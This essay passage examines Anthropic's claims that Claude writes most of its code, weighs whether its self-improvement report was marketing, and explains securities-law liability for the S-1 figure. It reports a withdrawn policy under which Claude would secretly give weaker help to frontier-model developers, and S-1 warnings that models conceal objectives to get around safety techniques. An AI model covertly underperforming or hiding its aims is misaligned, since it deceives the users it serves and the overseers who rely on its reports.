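Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* bluntly calls the report marketing. It says that when you add Anthropic's "white tower big thinking", "you truly have marketing gold". It argues that the AI business needs someone besides Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, to keep people believing that AI will accelerate and replace humans. It agrees with the report's main statements about the benefits and dangers of AI that builds itself, though it adds that nobody quite understands the process. It objects to the report's purpose and doesn't dispute the 80% figure.

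The report succeeded as publicity. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, use of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" surged on social media after Anthropic published the report.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a more serious accusation, that Anthropic was protecting its own lead. Within a week of the report, Anthropic released documentation for two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, disclosing that Claude would secretly give less effective help to anyone using it to develop frontier language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it said the hidden limits would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break those terms. Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers.

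Howard replied that if a lab wants to slow the race down, it should stop using its best model for its own frontier research and give everyone else access to it. He wrote that Anthropic "has chosen the opposite of the safe path", because it kept using its top model for that work and hindered others. He claimed that under his rule the frontier wouldn't advance "by definition", but a rival could use the model to build a better one. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, and he offered the rule as a test of whether Anthropic meant what it said.

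The hidden limits are the best evidence that Anthropic wanted to hold others back, because they would have slowed its rivals without affecting its own research. A company that sincerely believed its rivals were reckless might also have set such limits. But it could have refused the requests openly, and hiding the limits would have left researchers unable to tell whether a bad answer was a mistake or sabotage.

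It is less clear that a joint freeze would have favoured Anthropic. A freeze helps a leader whose rivals are catching up but hurts one that is pulling away. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no such speed-up, which suggests that Anthropic had something to lose from a freeze. But Mowshowitz describes the third quarter of 2026 as a rough patch in which Anthropic struggled against OpenAI.

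On the day the S-1 appeared, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, criticized it in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1*, subtitled "Buyer, beware of omissions" (Marcus, 2026). He pointed out that in some places Anthropic had "literally left out Q3", the most recent quarter, at a time when he suspected demand had weakened. Mowshowitz thinks the explanation is innocent, because Anthropic filed only 26 days after the quarter ended and couldn't have prepared full accounts to the required standard by then. The omission concerns revenue, and a company could delay news of a weak quarter and still count its code correctly.

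### How good the replies are

Anthropic had been issuing such warnings long before the listing. A month before the June report, Axios wrote that the company saw early signs of AI helping to build itself, and called it a lab "whose identity is wrapped around warning the world about AI risk". Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Axios also reported that OpenAI had published concerns about recursive self-improvement in December 2025. All this makes it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger to sell shares, though the warnings may have helped its business all along by attracting customers and staff.

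The timing is also weak evidence. The main figure covers May, so Anthropic could hardly have published it before June, but a company planning an advertisement might have chosen the same week.

A second defence is that sellers don't normally tell buyers that their product may become uncontrollable, but its strength depends on the warning. "Our AI may soon be able to build its successor" is frightening, but it also implies that the AI is extremely good. Other warnings seem unlikely to help sell Claude to a customer such as a bank. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

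The report's caveats also count in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic led with 80% when its executives had been saying 90% or more, and it said the eightfold rise in code overstated the productivity gain. But the eightfold figure appears near the top of the report and the caveat much further down. A company that wanted both attention and accuracy might have arranged the report this way.

A dispute with the US government is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because its principles cost it money. Anthropic refused to agree that the government could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a national security risk. Anthropic was still fighting that decision in court when it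 filed the S-1. This shows that the company will sometimes give up business for a principle, but the principle concerned military and police uses of AI. Anthropic hasn't yet made a comparable sacrifice to slow AI development.

Mixed motives seem the most likely explanation. Anthropic can believe both that AI which builds itself is dangerous and that Anthropic should be the first to develop it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

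Almost none of this evidence bears on whether Claude wrote 80% of the code, because a company's motives don't determine whether its count is accurate. One exception is the earlier dispute over Amodei's statement that Claude wrote 90% of the code on many teams, where Redwood Research put the share of merged lines at only about 50%. Anthropic's leaders had publicly made the share sound higher than this narrower count did, as one would expect from people with a product to promote. That is a good reason to trust a defined figure more than an executive's remark in an interview. With the defined figure, a marketing motive is more likely to have influenced which true numbers Anthropic published than to have led it to publish a false one.

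### The claim as a statement to investors

Anthropic repeated the claim in its S-1, this time as more than 90% of the code contributed in September, and an error there would have much more serious legal consequences. An investor misled by the June report would generally have to prove that Anthropic deceived her knowingly or recklessly. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, she can sue over a registration document without proving that if, when it took effect, the document contained an untrue statement of a material fact or was misleading because it left out a fact. Anthropic could lose even if everyone involved had acted in good faith.

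A fact is material if a reasonable investor would very probably consider it important. If the true figure for September was 60%, the statement would be false, and an investor could argue that the error was material because it made Claude Code look far more capable than it was. If the true figure was 88%, the statement would still be false, but few people would have paid less for the shares. The hardest case would be a figure that is correct only under an unusual definition, such as one that credits Claude with every old function it moves to a new file. A court would then have to decide whether investors needed to know the definition.

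If the shares fell from $83 to $60 when the truth came out, an investor who bought in the public offering could claim up to $23 a share. Across all 1.127 billion shares in the offering, that comes to about $26 billion. Anthropic could reduce this amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall, as would be likely if the whole technology sector had dropped the same week.

Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, but they have a defence if they investigated reasonably and believed the document. Banks' lawyers therefore usually ask a company for records that support its factual claims. Someone outside Anthropic's engineering teams has probably asked where the 90% comes from. But lawyers mainly check whether the records support the claim, and they are unlikely to test whether the attribution procedure can tell Claude's lines from a person's.

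In the roadshow video, Anthropic says it has become "incredibly good" at running its models on different chips. Lawyers call such vague praise puffery. No investor could prove it false, and courts assume that reasonable investors don't rely on it. The claim of "more than 90% in September", however, is a statement about the past that someone can check against records.

Forecasts fall in between. A 1995 law protects many companies' forecasts if suitable warnings accompany them. It excludes initial public offerings, but courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings. A company can also be liable for a sentence that starts with "we believe" if it didn't believe it or hid facts that undercut the belief. If Anthropic forecasts that Claude will discover better training methods by itself and this never happens, that alone doesn't make Anthropic liable, but it could be liable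 if its own tests had already suggested that the forecast was hopeless.

These rules give companies a good reason to write long warnings. Anthropic's fill about 94 of its filing's roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares their 69,800 words with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length alone is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is, and Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it downplays the danger.

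In one of the warnings, Anthropic tells investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. It says that if the models behaved in unintended ways, they could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, adds that the company warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with AI agents. Anthropic is therefore presenting as a risk the same high share that helps it sell Claude Code. Such a warning protects the company only if the problem has not already occurred, because courts have let investors sue companies that described existing problems as hypothetical risks.

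Auditors don't verify the 90% figure. They check a company's financial statements, for instance by comparing a sample of recorded sales with contracts and payments, and give an opinion on whether the statements are fairly presented. They usually read the rest of the document for conflicts with the accounts. The banks may also ask them to compare particular numbers with the accounting records, but a count of merged lines comes from the company's code-hosting system, so they have no accounting record to compare it with.

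The SEC doesn't vouch for the claim either. The cover of the S-1 states that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff review such filings and send the company letters with questions, often about how it calculates the measures it reports. They publish the letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The letters may show whether the staff asked Anthropic to define a "contribution".
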